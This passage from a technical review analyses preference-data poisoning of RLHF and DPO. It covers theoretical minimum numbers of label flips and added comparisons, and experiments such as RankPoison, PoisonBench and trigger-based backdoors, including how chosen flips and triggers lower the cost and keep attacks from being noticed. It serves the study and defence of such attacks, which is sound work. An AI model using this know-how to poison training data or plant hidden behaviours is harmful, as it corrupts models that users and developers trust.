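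An example with one feature shows how an attacker can use fewer flips. Suppose an attack flips two comparisons whose feature differences are both 1. Flipping one comparison with a difference of 2 would have the same effect. If an attack flips one comparison with a difference of 1 and another with a difference of −1, and both labels favour the first response, the flips cancel and the attacker can leave both out.

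With n features and N comparisons, the programme has n equations to satisfy, one per feature, and N quantities to vary, so at least N − n independent directions of change have no effect on the reward model. A reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons with 3,072 features has at least 157,728 such directions, which gives the attacker a lot of room to find a smaller set of flips with the same effect. With more features than comparisons, there may be no room. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features can't lower the minimum number of flips if the new features can express everything the old ones could and the target stays the same.

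The number of features also limits the effect of rounding. If every original label is 0 or 1, some optimal solution changes the labels of at most n pairs by a fraction and either fully flips or leaves unchanged all the others. When N is much larger than n, the fractional changes affect only a small part of the dataset.

### Bounds on the fractional minimum

To estimate the minimum without solving the programme, Kusaka and colleagues take the part of the original attack that influences the fit. Among all changes that satisfy the feature equation, let u be the one with the smallest sum of squares. The minimum cost is at least

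Σ uᵢ² / max |uᵢ|.

The minimum number of flips is at most Σ |uᵢ|, provided that adding u to the original probabilities keeps them all between 0 and 1. In the 1,000-comparison example, u spreads the 300 flips evenly by lowering the probability for each comparison by 0.3. The lower bound is (1,000 × 0.09)/0.3 = 300 flips, and the original attack used 300, so no attack can reach the same target with fewer.

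If some probabilities would leave the permitted range, the theorem uses a mixture of u and the original attack that keeps them within it. This works only if the attacked probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In an ordinary dataset with one label per pair, every probability is 0 or 1, so the mixture is just the original attack. The upper bound therefore does not guarantee any improvement over the original attack in the most common case.

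In tests on synthetic data with random features, Kusaka and colleagues did find that fewer flips could achieve the same effect. They started from attacks that flipped 10% of the labels, either at random or to raise the reward of responses with a high value on one feature. The number of flips needed began to fall once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. The minimum stayed below Σ |uᵢ| wherever Σ |uᵢ| was less than the original number of flips, though the theorem didn't guarantee this. Σ |uᵢ| was three to four times the lower bound. The reduction grew faster with dataset size for random flips than for targeted ones. This makes sense because random flips often cancel one another, so a random attack has more wasted flips to remove than a targeted one.

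### When training also changes the features

Developers usually train the whole language model, which changes the features as well as their weights. Several reward models may then fit the labels equally well, so Kusaka and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target is one of the best fits. They then consider the worst case for the defender, in which the model's features reduce to a single feature proportional to the target reward. This reduces the n equations to one, and the number of flips needed can fall much further.

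The result is a valid lower bound, but it doesn't establish that an attack at that cost would work. The proof shows only that the target's weights are the best for frozen features, but the learner can find better features. Suppose two pairs of responses have feature differences of 1 and 2, and the labels for each pair favour the first response 80% of the time. The target reward implies probabilities of 60% and about 69%. Changing both labels to match costs 0.308. If the features are frozen, the attacker can get the same fit at a cost of 0.208 by leaving the first pair alone and lowering the second to about 59%. But a model that can learn new features will fit 80% and 59%, which gives it a lower loss than the target reward would. A model flexible enough for the worst case to be possible will often be able to avoid it in this way.

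Kusaka and colleagues themselves call this bound too conservative for practice, and note that training may reach a different solution or stop before reaching the best one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what happens to real models.

### Fewer flips, but often a weaker effect

For that experiment, Kusaka and colleagues started with RankPoison, an earlier attack that flips labels to make a model's answers longer, and set it to flip 5% of the training labels. They used the convex programme to look for an attack that has the same effect with fewer flips, treating the model's initial features as fixed. Then they trained the entire model with DPO on each version of the labels. They measured success by the average increase in answer length relative to a model trained on the unaltered labels.

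PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907 comparisons and HH-RLHF has 160,800. The three models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Length increase with 5% flipped | Length increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
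| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reductions rise with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases, as the theory predicts. They are moderate in absolute terms. The largest lowers the number of flips on HH-RLHF from 8,040 (5% of the labels) to about 5,600 (3.5%).

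The attack also became weaker in four of the six cases. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack used 30% fewer flips and produced half the increase in length. The declines for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are uncertain, because the standard errors for the original attack were 36 and 55 percentage points. For Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the attack with fewer flips had the stronger effect, by more than the standard errors would explain.

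An attack that makes fewer flips but has a weaker effect isn't necessarily more efficient. Kusaka and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is RankPoison with a limit of 3.5% instead of 5%. Without it, we can't tell how much of the remaining effect is due to the convex programme and how much RankPoison would also produce with fewer flips.

They found no way to reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, which has 3,820 comparisons. Setting aside a fifth for testing leaves 3,056 for training, just under the 3,072 features of the smallest model. In that case, the theory rules out achieving the same result with fewer flips. This doesn't make a small dataset safer overall, since 5% of this training set is only about 150 labels.

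### Full knowledge and linear features

Both analyses assume that the attacker knows every label and the exact features, and the attacker studied by Yang and colleagues also knows β, the penalty and the reference policy. An annotator, however, may not even know which model the developer will train. Knowing the features matters most, because flips that add up to the right total under one set of features will generally miss it under another.

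The minimum applies to an attacker who can flip any comparison, but an annotator can flip only the ones assigned to them. In the 1,000-comparison example, an annotator who supplied 200 of the answers could not make the 300 flips that the target requires. So for a learner with linear features, the calculated minimum is a cautious figure for a defender to use.

That caution doesn't hold when the features aren't linear. Yang and colleagues show that for a neural network, a flip still changes the gradient by exactly β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, but this amount changes as the network learns. An attacker can calculate it at the target and choose flips that make the gradient zero there, but training may still end elsewhere because a network's loss can have many points with zero gradient. An attack could take more or fewer flips than the linear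 calculation suggests.

A separate reward model that is linear in fixed features has the same constant shift as log-linear DPO, but without the factor β. The attacker controls only the reward in this case, and the policy depends on a second stage of training that the flip count doesn't include.

The experiments by Kusaka and colleagues show roughly how far real training departs from the linear account. If the features had stayed fixed, training had reached the best fit and rounding had made no difference, the two columns of length increases would be the same. Instead, the attack with fewer flips had from about half to one and a half times the original effect. Nobody has measured how much of that variation comes from rounding, changing features or training for only three passes over the data.

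The target in these experiments was also narrower than an attacker would need, because it was to reproduce the whole reward model that RankPoison's labels would create, while the attacker only wants longer answers. Many other reward models would also lengthen answers, and some may take fewer flips than the minimum for this one.

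## The cost of adding new comparisons

An attacker who supplies data can leave every existing label alone and add new comparisons instead. Nika and colleagues ask how few additions would bring a learner close to a target policy π†. If k is the number of added comparisons, the attacker's problem is to

minimise k
subject to ‖π† − π̂‖₁ ≤ ε,

where the learner trains π̂ on the N existing comparisons together with the k new ones. The attacker knows the existing data, the reference policy and the learning method. Rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and, except where the target is deterministic, policies are log-linear. The researchers leave open whether such attacks are feasible for more general models.

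The paper also assumes that for any vector z, the attacker can find two trajectories whose features differ by exactly z. This is hard to achieve with real text, and it conflicts with the paper's definitions, which limit feature vectors to length 1, so the feature vectors of two responses to a prompt can differ by at most 2. The paper adds a condition on the length of the task to keep the invented pairs within this range. However, the condition covers only pairs that differ in the direction of the target reward, and an attack on existing data often needs pairs that differ in other directions.

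### How far one comparison can pull

Suppose the learner's reward has weights ω, and the attacker adds a comparison in which the preferred trajectory's features exceed the other's by z. This pulls the fit in the direction z with strength

1 / (1 + e^(ω·z)),

which is the probability that the current reward gives to the opposite answer. If z is long, the reward soon predicts the answer with confidence and the pull fades. If z is short, the pull is small from the start. Measured along ω, it equals x/(1 + e^x) with x = ω·z. This has a maximum of about 0.2785, written ξ below, at x ≈ 1.28, where the model expects the attacker's answer 78% of the time.

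With no existing data, the attacker only has to overcome the penalty (λ/2)‖ω‖², which keeps the fitted weights small. The penalty's gradient at the target weights ω† has inner product λ‖ω†‖² with ω†, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/ξ comparisons. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) proves that this number, rounded up, is the exact minimum for teaching chosen weights to a logistic regression learner, and Nika and colleagues build on that result.

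In a space where each point is a reward function, some region contains the rewards that produce the target policy. The reward fitted to the honest data is usually outside that region, and each added comparison moves it closer. If it is already inside, the attacker doesn't need to add any comparisons. The region has flat sides if there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and curved sides if there is. Each flat side marks where the target policy stops beating one alternative policy. For DPO, the points are policy parameters and the region is a ball around the target policy's parameters.

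### Reward learning without a reference penalty

Here the target is a deterministic policy, and the attacker makes it beat every alternative by a margin ε′. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the differences in average features between the target and each policy that departs from it in one state, and let s be its smallest singular value. For S states and A actions, the cheapest attack satisfies

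k ≤ ⌈ ((2N + λ)/ξ) · ( ε′²SA/s² + ‖ω̄‖ε′√(SA)/s ) ⌉,

where ω̄ holds the reward weights fitted to the honest data. From an empty dataset, the bound is

k ≤ ⌈ λε′²SA / (ξs²) ⌉.

More states and actions mean more alternatives to beat. If s is small, some combination of these feature differences nearly cancels out, so the reward may need large weights to keep the margins.

Both are upper bounds, and the attacker largely chooses the margin in them. A learner that finds the exact best policy needs only the right ranking, however small the margin. If the attacker could produce any feature difference, one comparison would be enough when the dataset starts empty, because fitting a single pair that differs in the direction ω† gives a reward proportional to ω†. Liu and Zhu find the same for classifiers without a bias term, where one example is enough to teach the decision boundary, even if teaching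 the exact weights would take many.

Without that power, the number of comparisons the attacker needs depends heavily on the number of states. In a one-step problem with 121 states, five actions and a separate feature for every state-action pair, setting λ = 1 and ε′ = 0.2 gives s = 1 and an empty-dataset bound of 87. But comparing two actions in one state involves only that state's features, so all five actions in any state without a comparison keep the same fitted reward. The attacker therefore needs 121 comparisons, one per state, which is more than the supposed upper bound. The number of actions doesn't affect this count, since one win puts the target action ahead of the other four.

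### Reward learning with a reference penalty

When the second stage of training penalises departures from the reference policy π₀ with strength β, the reward has to be large enough to overcome that penalty. Nika and colleagues give the bound

k ≤ O( β²(KL(π†‖π₀) − ε′)² / ((1 − γ)²c²‖Γ‖²) + N / ((1 − γ)⁴c⁴) ).

KL(π†‖π₀) is the divergence of the target from the reference, and ε′ is now the divergence from the target that the attacker will accept. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the effective length of the task. For a chatbot, γ is 0. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the honest data is c. Γ is the average difference in trajectory features between starting with the target's action and starting with the learned policy's action, if the learned policy chooses every later action.

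For weights ω† that produce the target exactly, they give the simpler bound

k ≤ ⌈ (λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖/(1 − γ)²) / ξ ⌉,

which becomes ⌈λ‖ω†‖²/ξ⌉ when N is zero. In a one-step problem where the reward and the policy use the same features, the weights β(θ† − θ_μ) produce the target, where θ† and θ_μ are the parameters of the target and reference policies. The bound for an empty dataset therefore grows with the square of β and with the square of the distance between the two policies' parameters.

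The longer bound is a poor guide to what makes an attack require more added comparisons. Its proof ends with N² where the theorem has N. It also suggests that an attack needs more additions where the honest data cover some direction badly, although the attacker has fewer honest comparisons to outweigh there. This effect is extreme because c enters the bound to the fourth power. With 768 features of the permitted length, c can't exceed 4/768, so the second term is more than a billion times N before counting the constant hidden in the O. The first term grows without limit as Γ approaches zero, although the paper remarks that a zero Γ means fewer additions. These problems probably come from the method of proof, which bounds the size of the fitted weights by inverting a matrix.

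### DPO, and a case worked through

Let R be the distance ‖θ† − θ_μ‖, let θ̄ be the parameters that DPO learns from the honest data, and let E be ‖θ̄ − θ†‖. The tolerance √ε′ is the distance from θ† at which the attack still succeeds. With existing data, the upper bound is

k ≤ 2 ⌈ (βN + λ) · |E² − ε′²| / (2ξE) · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_μ‖ + √ε′) ⌉

and the lower bound is

k ≥ 2 ⌈ λ(R − √ε′)² / (2ξ) ⌉ − N.

From an empty dataset, both bounds become

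2 ⌈ λ(R − √ε′)² / (2ξ) ⌉.

The upper and lower bounds hold for different values of ε′, so they bracket the cost of reaching a given policy but don't determine it exactly. The lower bound also relies on the faulty inference, discussed earlier, that close policies have close parameters.

The earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, 700 of which favour A, shows how wide the bracket is. Let A have feature 1 and B feature 0, let β be 1, and suppose the reference policy chooses equally between them. A target that chooses A 40% of the time has θ† = −0.405, and the honest data give θ̄ = 0.847. Take λ as 0.001 and the tolerance as negligible. Then E is 1.253, and the upper bound is about

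1,000 × 1.253 × (3 × 0.405) / 0.2785 ≈ 5,470.

The lower bound is 2 − 1,000, or −998.

The true cost lies between them and depends on which pairs of answers the attacker can write. The gradient at the target is −300, as in the analysis of flips. Each added comparison that favours B over A contributes 0.4 towards cancelling it, so the attacker needs 750 of them, as found earlier. A pair whose features differ by 2, the most the definitions allow, contributes about 0.615, so 488 such pairs are enough. With no limit on the difference, the attacker would use pairs that differ by about 3.15 and need 437.

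### Does the cost grow with the clean dataset?

These theorems don't show that the number of additions an attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the original dataset, N, although Yang and colleagues read them that way in their paper on label flips. The terms proportional to N appear in the upper bounds, which cap the number of additions the smallest successful attack needs but don't set a minimum. The only lower bound that accounts for existing data is for DPO, and it falls by one with every honest comparison because, in the attacker's best case, the existing data could already be part of the ideal attack dataset.

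The claim is nonetheless right in an important case. One added comparison contributes less than 2β to DPO's gradient if no feature vector is longer than 1. To reach the target exactly, the attacker therefore needs more than

‖g†‖ / (2β)

additions, where g† is the gradient of the honest loss at the target. Since g† grows with the honest dataset when the proportions stay the same, 10,000 answers in the example would raise the cost from 488 additions to 4,875.

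This argument depends on the limit on feature length. For chosen reward weights ω†, Nika and colleagues count |ω†·g|/ξ additions, rounded up, where g is the gradient of the reward-fitting loss at those weights. This count can leave out most of the additions the attacker needs. Suppose the target gives one prompt's feature a weight of 1, and the honest answers about that prompt fit the target perfectly. On a second prompt with its own feature, the target is indifferent between responses C and D, whose features differ by 1, but 70 of 100 people chose C. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives one addition. But the attacker has to cancel a gradient of 20 on the second prompt, which takes 40 extra answers for D. A single added pair could do this only if its features differed by about 40.

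The cost depends on how many honest comparisons conflict with the target. Suppose a developer adds 9,000 comparisons about other prompts to the original 1,000, and that these involve separate features and the target already fits them. They add nothing to g†, so the cost stays at 488. The linear rule therefore holds for more data of the same kind, but adding data on unrelated subjects gives no protection. Language-model experiments usually vary the share of added data, and *PoisonBench* (2024) reports a log-linear relation between that share and the attack's effect.

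### Whether DPO is harder to attack

Nika and colleagues also compare the two training routes in one-step problems. If k_DPO and k_RLHF are the minimum numbers of additions, they prove that k_DPO ≥ κ · k_RLHF, where

κ = ( λ(R − √ε′)²/ξ − N ) / ⌈ (λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖)/ξ ⌉.

They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to the two-stage method as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that both policies are log-linear and that some reward weights ω† produce the target policy. It also assumes that λ has the same value in both methods, though λ penalises reward weights in the two-stage method and policy parameters in DPO.

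When the reward and the policy use the same features, this last condition explains the whole difference. Substituting ω = β(θ − θ_μ) turns the DPO loss into the reward-fitting loss with λ/β² in place of λ, and the resulting policies are identical. If R is 10, β is 0.1, λ is 1 and there is no existing data, the attack needs 360 added comparisons against DPO and four against reward learning. If λ is set to 0.01 for DPO alone, the attack needs four against DPO as well. The theorem compares two strengths of penalty, and a developer could reverse the result by changing λ.

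The same substitution simplifies the count for DPO. Nika and colleagues think the reference parameters make the problem different from ordinary logistic regression, so they use two kinds of pairs in equal numbers, and their formula always gives an even number. The substitution removes this difference, so Liu and Zhu's count applies directly, and the attack can need one fewer pair.

With existing data, κ is rarely informative. It is positive only if λ(R − √ε′)² exceeds ξN. For 10,000 comparisons and λ = 1, R has to be at least 53, which could multiply the odds between two responses by about 10²³ if their features differ by 1 in the right direction. With β = 0.1 and shared features, R would have to exceed 2,000 before κ passed 1 and the theorem showed that DPO is costlier to attack. The assumption of a large distance or a small dataset therefore seems restrictive, although Nika and colleagues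 call it unrestrictive.

### When an attacker would rather add

For the same pair of responses, adding a comparison always shifts DPO's gradient less than a flip does. The ratio of the addition's shift to the flip's is the probability of the opposite answer under the reward that DPO infers from the target and reference policies. In the example, this ratio was 0.4.

An attacker can still need fewer additions than flips if the existing pairs are too similar. In the worked case, an added pair that differs by 2 contributes 0.615, which is more than the attacker gains by flipping a comparison whose responses differ by less than 0.615 in the same direction. Flipping every existing comparison may also not produce a large enough shift, while the attacker can always add more pairs.

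Adding comparisons is most clearly useful when the dataset doesn't cover a subject. Suppose it has no comparisons of two possible answers to some prompt, and the reference policy chooses equally between them. Flipping existing labels can't change that if the other comparisons involve different features. If β is 1, λ is 0.001 and the two answers' features differ by 1, adding a single comparison of them makes the policy choose one answer 99.5% of the time. An attacker who wanted exactly 90% from one added comparison would need to use a different pair, whose features differ by only about 0.004. If λ is 1, reaching 90% takes 22 comparisons with a feature difference of 1, or 18 if the attacker can choose the difference freely.

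An attacker's access may determine whether they flip labels or add comparisons before these calculations matter, since an annotator usually can't add pairs and a contributor to a public dataset usually can't change other people's labels. Someone who controls the whole file can do both, a case neither paper covers. That attacker could flip comparisons where the honest data already contain widely differing pairs and add new ones where the data have none.

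## Cost and success measured on language models

The minimum costs in the last two sections apply when the features are fixed and the attacker knows them exactly. Experiments on language models use real networks, whose features can change during training. These experiments show how much a given number of altered comparisons changes a model, but not whether fewer would have had the same effect.

### Flips, additions and triggers

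Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced RankPoison, an attack that makes a model's answers longer, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), an early version of *RLHFPoison*. Kusaka and colleagues later tried to reduce the number of flips the attack needs. Longer answers cost more when companies charge by the token. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by the two-stage route, using harmlessness labels from a dataset of 330,000 comparisons. The attacked model gave longer answers than an unattacked model on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens.

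In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the narrower goal of promoting or demoting a particular response. They attacked the same model with 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the promoted response at least as high as the others, and flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate. When they flipped 1% of the labels and trained a policy on the resulting reward model, the policy gave the promoted response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

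These costs are very low, partly because of the dataset. Wu and colleagues note that it covers relatively few prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve identical or similar responses, and flipping the label on any of them affects the target. In simulated robot tasks, the same researchers had to flip 10% of the labels to reach a success rate of about 90% in one task and just over 50% in two others. The language-model figures also come from a single training run, while the robot figures are averages over five.

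Baumgärtner and colleagues added comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. They tried to make a model mention one of six names, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively, and tested each combination of name and sentiment on two datasets. They added 3,500 comparisons to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), about 1% of its original size, and 2,000 to a subset of HH-RLHF, about 4.6%. The 1% figure for SHP understates the manipulation because they also added 2,000 of the planted responses, equal to 5.1% of the original examples, to the data for an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate preferred answers.

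They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more frequent during training and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the 12 positive attacks, the wanted mentions reached at least 95% of answers. No negative attack reached that level, and five stayed at 3% or below, so the same number of additions can have very different effects depending on the target.

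Other attacks add a trigger to the altered prompts so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* needs 3 to 4% of the data to draw harmful answers from a model trained by the two-stage route. They tested a similar attack on DPO using 42,537 comparisons from HH-RLHF, flipping the labels of some and adding a trigger to their prompts. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 210, had a clear effect when those comparisons were well chosen.

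*PoisonBench* tested 22 models, all trained with DPO, whereas earlier work had tested only a few. In one test, the attacker altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger made the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In another, the attacker altered 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so that a trigger made one of these qualities worse.

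| Study and learner | Unit | Criterion | Share altered | Number altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B reward model | Flip | Promoted response scores at least as high as others | 0.3% | 90 | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues, policy trained on that kind of reward model | Flip | Policy gives the promoted response | 1%, 3%, 5% | 300, 900, 1,500 | 93%, 93.5%, 99% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, FLAN-T5 reward model, HH-RLHF | Addition | Planted response beats the original winner | 0, 2.3%, 4.6% | 0, 1,000, 2,000 | 22%, 86%, 88% |
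| Baumgärtner and colleagues, FLAN-T5 reward model, SHP | Addition | Planted response beats the original winner | 0, 0.6%, 1.0% | 0, 2,000, 3,500 | 65%, 79%, 90% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, Llama 2 7B with DPO, random choice | Flip with trigger | Harmfulness as rated by GPT-4, from 1 to 5 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 5% | 43, 213, 425, 1,701, 2,127 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.2, 3.4, 2.9 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, the same, selective choice | Flip with trigger | Harmfulness as rated by GPT-4, from 1 to 5 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 5% | 43, 213, 425, 1,701, 2,127 | 2.3, 3.4, 3.5, 4.2, 4.3 |
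| *PoisonBench*, 22 models, HH-RLHF | Rewritten pair with trigger | Rise in mentions, averaged over four targets | 3% | 4,824 | 0.7 to 82 points |
| *PoisonBench*, 22 models, UltraFeedback | Flip with trigger | Fall in helpfulness score | 5% | 3,098 | 21 to 58 points |

Most of the counts can be calculated from the shares and the size of each dataset. For additions, the share is measured against the size of the original dataset. The harmfulness ratings are for models trained for five passes over the data.

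*PoisonBench* altered the same number of comparisons for every model, but the results varied widely. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The wording of the trigger mattered just as much. When only the trigger changed, the rise in mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b ranged from 5 to 97 points.

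### A gradual rise that can look like a threshold

*PoisonBench* also contains the most detailed cost curves. For three models and two of the names, the researchers varied the altered share r from 0.01% to 5% and measured the frequency f with which the model mentioned the name. They fitted the formula

log f = a · r + b

and found that it described most of the curves well. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen-1.5-14b, a is about 154 and b is −7.36. If the logarithm is natural, as the size of the frequencies suggests, each extra percentage point of altered data multiplies the frequency by about 4.7. The fitted frequency is 0.06% without manipulation, 0.3% when the share is 1%, 1.4% at 2%, 6.5% at 3% and 30% at 4%. Someone who looked only at the percentages might think the attack begins to work at about 3%, although the formula has no threshold.

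The formula can't hold over the whole range, because at 5% it gives a frequency of 140%. It also fits poorly with the main experiment, in which altering 3% of the data raised the same model's mentions of Tesla by 65 points. A logistic curve would be more plausible. Since a reward difference multiplies the odds between two responses, the odds grow exponentially if each altered comparison adds about the same amount to that difference. While mentions are rare, their frequency grows almost as fast as the odds, but it levels off as it approaches 100%.

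The paper's formula suggests that altering a very small share of the data would not substantially change a model. Altering 0.1% of HH-RLHF, or about 160 comparisons, would make Qwen-1.5-14b mention Tesla only about a sixth more often, raising the frequency from 0.064% to 0.074%. The paper nevertheless concludes from the formula that even a minimal amount of altered data can change a model substantially.

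When Pathmanathan and colleagues flip labels at random, the harmfulness rating hardly changes up to 1% and is much higher at 4%. This also looks like a threshold, but they tested nothing in between, so the rise could be gradual. The ratings are also noisy enough that 5% appears less effective than 4%. A second measure, based on an unattacked reward model's scores, rises from 3.0 to 4.3 between the same two shares.

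Training longer lowers the number of flips needed for a given effect. With 0.5% of the data altered selectively, the harmfulness rating was 2.1 after two training passes and 3.4 after five. A lower β also made the attack more effective, because it let the model move further from its reference policy. The number of flips needed to attack a neural network therefore depends on the training settings as well as the dataset.

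For some attacks, how success grows with the budget depends on which part of the target an experimenter measures. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models for HH-RLHF, the first 1,000 additions raised the rate at which planted responses beat the original winners from 22% to 86%. The next 1,000 raised it by only two points, so an attacker who only wanted mentions could have stopped at 1,000. But the attacker also wanted the mentions to have the right tone, which took more additions. The reward model preferred the intended tone to its opposite in 50% of pairs without an attack, 58% with 1,000 additions and 92% with 2,000.

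### From a learned preference to an actual answer

A reward model can favour a response that the policy never gives. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policy with best-of-N, in which the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. They repeated this three times. If the policy never writes an answer with the planted name, no such answer can be selected for training.

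Once such answers appear, their frequency can rise very fast. If each of the 32 answers to a prompt independently has a 1% chance of including the name, and selecting by reward always favors an answer that does, the selected answer will include it for 28% of prompts. With a 5% chance, the figure is 81%. In one of the positive attacks on HH-RLHF, the share of answers with the wanted mention rose from 9% before the first round to 53%, 97% and 100% after successive rounds. In a negative attack using the same name, the share rose from 2% to 9%, 27% and 56%.

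Every attack succeeded if the wanted mention appeared in more than 5.3% of answers before best-of-N training. With one exception, attacks failed if the reward model preferred planted responses to the original winners in less than 82.8% of pairs. These rough cut-offs come from 24 attacks on one policy model and depend on the number of rounds, so they are not general constants. The exception, a negative attack on Coca-Cola, reached 11% only in the third round, and more training might have pushed other weak attacks past the 10% standard too.

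A similar gap appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) includes a test with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned.

The paper uses HH-RLHF with a trigger related to AI, and the target is an unsolicited negative opinion of AI. Training increased the attack's success on new prompts for both models tested. But even with 10% of pairs altered, the models' learned preference for the planted responses carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. DPO changes the relative probability of two given responses, so the preferred one can become more likely relative to the other while remaining too unlikely for the model to produce.

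### Chosen and random comparisons

The harmfulness ratings from Pathmanathan and colleagues give the clearest measure of how much careful selection reduces the number of flips needed. With 213 chosen flips, the rating was about the same as with 1,701 random ones, an eightfold reduction. On their other measure, 425 chosen flips matched 1,701 random ones, a fourfold reduction. The advantage appeared only with more training, since after two passes over the data, 213 chosen flips did hardly better than 213 random ones.

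In attacks without a trigger, choosing which comparisons to flip made less difference. Flipping a chosen 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

The advantage also depends on knowing the model. The researchers identified the most influential comparisons separately for three models. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and for Gemma 7B had 22% of their comparisons in common, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance. Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An annotator who guesses the wrong model could therefore lose most of the advantage.

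Wang, Wu and colleagues report that label flips chosen by RankPoison made answers about 23 tokens longer on average, compared with about 10 for random flips. In a version of the attack with a trigger, random flips raised the rate at which the reward model preferred the longer answer from 33% to 59%. Flips made without regard to length could move this rate towards 50% but not past it, so the random flips were probably drawn from pairs in which a flip favoured the longer answer. If so, the comparison understates how much selection helps.

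Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than the two-stage route. Their evidence supports this only when the attacker chooses which comparisons to flip, since random flipping required changing about 4 to 5% of the data for both. They report that *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* found no benefit from selecting comparisons in the two-stage route. But that attack used a different selection method. A better one might exist, and they leave the search for one to future work.

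Switching from DPO to a related algorithm made a modest difference in *PoisonBench*. In attacks on the helpfulness and harmlessness of Llama-2-7b, the average drop was 30 points with DPO and between 23 and 29 with four alternatives. One of these, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels called rDPO, reduced the drop by only about one point.

### Side effects on ordinary quality

An attack that damages a model's general performance is easier to notice, so experimenters measure that too. They usually check how often the reward model agrees with honest labels, and most attacks barely change this rate. In the HH-RLHF experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, agreement was 71.8% with or without 2,000 planted pairs. RankPoison lowered agreement from 69.9% to 69.0%.

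This test misses changes that users would see. RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, although it includes a safeguard meant to protect safety. Without that safeguard, answers grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.7% of them were harmful. Random flips produced shorter answers than RankPoison did, and more of them were harmful (13.7%). The attack that lengthens answers most for a given number of flips is therefore not the hardest to notice.

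The most successful attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues would also be conspicuous, because the model mentioned the planted name in nearly every answer, even where it was irrelevant. A trigger reduces this problem. In *PoisonBench*, most attacked models differed from unattacked ones by less than two points on the targeted behaviour when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was present, answers could become worse in other ways. Judges preferred the unattacked Qwen-1.5-14b's answers to the dataset's own on helpfulness in 58% of cases, but this fell to between 26% and 51% after the four attacks.

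### Share or absolute number

Most of these experiments can't show whether success depends on the share or the number of altered comparisons, because they vary the attack within a dataset of fixed size, where doubling the share also doubles the number.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs, in the same mixture, to both HH-RLHF and SHP, which is about eight times as large. The resulting reward models scored the planted responses above the original winners in 88% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 79% on SHP. Without the attack, the rates were 22% and 65%, so the additions multiplied the odds of winning by about 25 on HH-RLHF but only about 2 on SHP. Dataset size may not be the only reason for the much weaker effect on SHP, because the datasets also differ in their subjects and the length of their answers.

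In the work on false news described earlier, by contrast, Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share. The strongest evidence for a fixed number comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in pretraining text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The number of documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. If the same number works in a dataset about 40 times as large, the required share is about one-fortieth.

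This may not carry over to preference labels. A malicious document contains the text the attacker wants the model to produce, and the model learns to imitate it, whereas a flipped label adds no text. Altered comparisons also usually have to overcome the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

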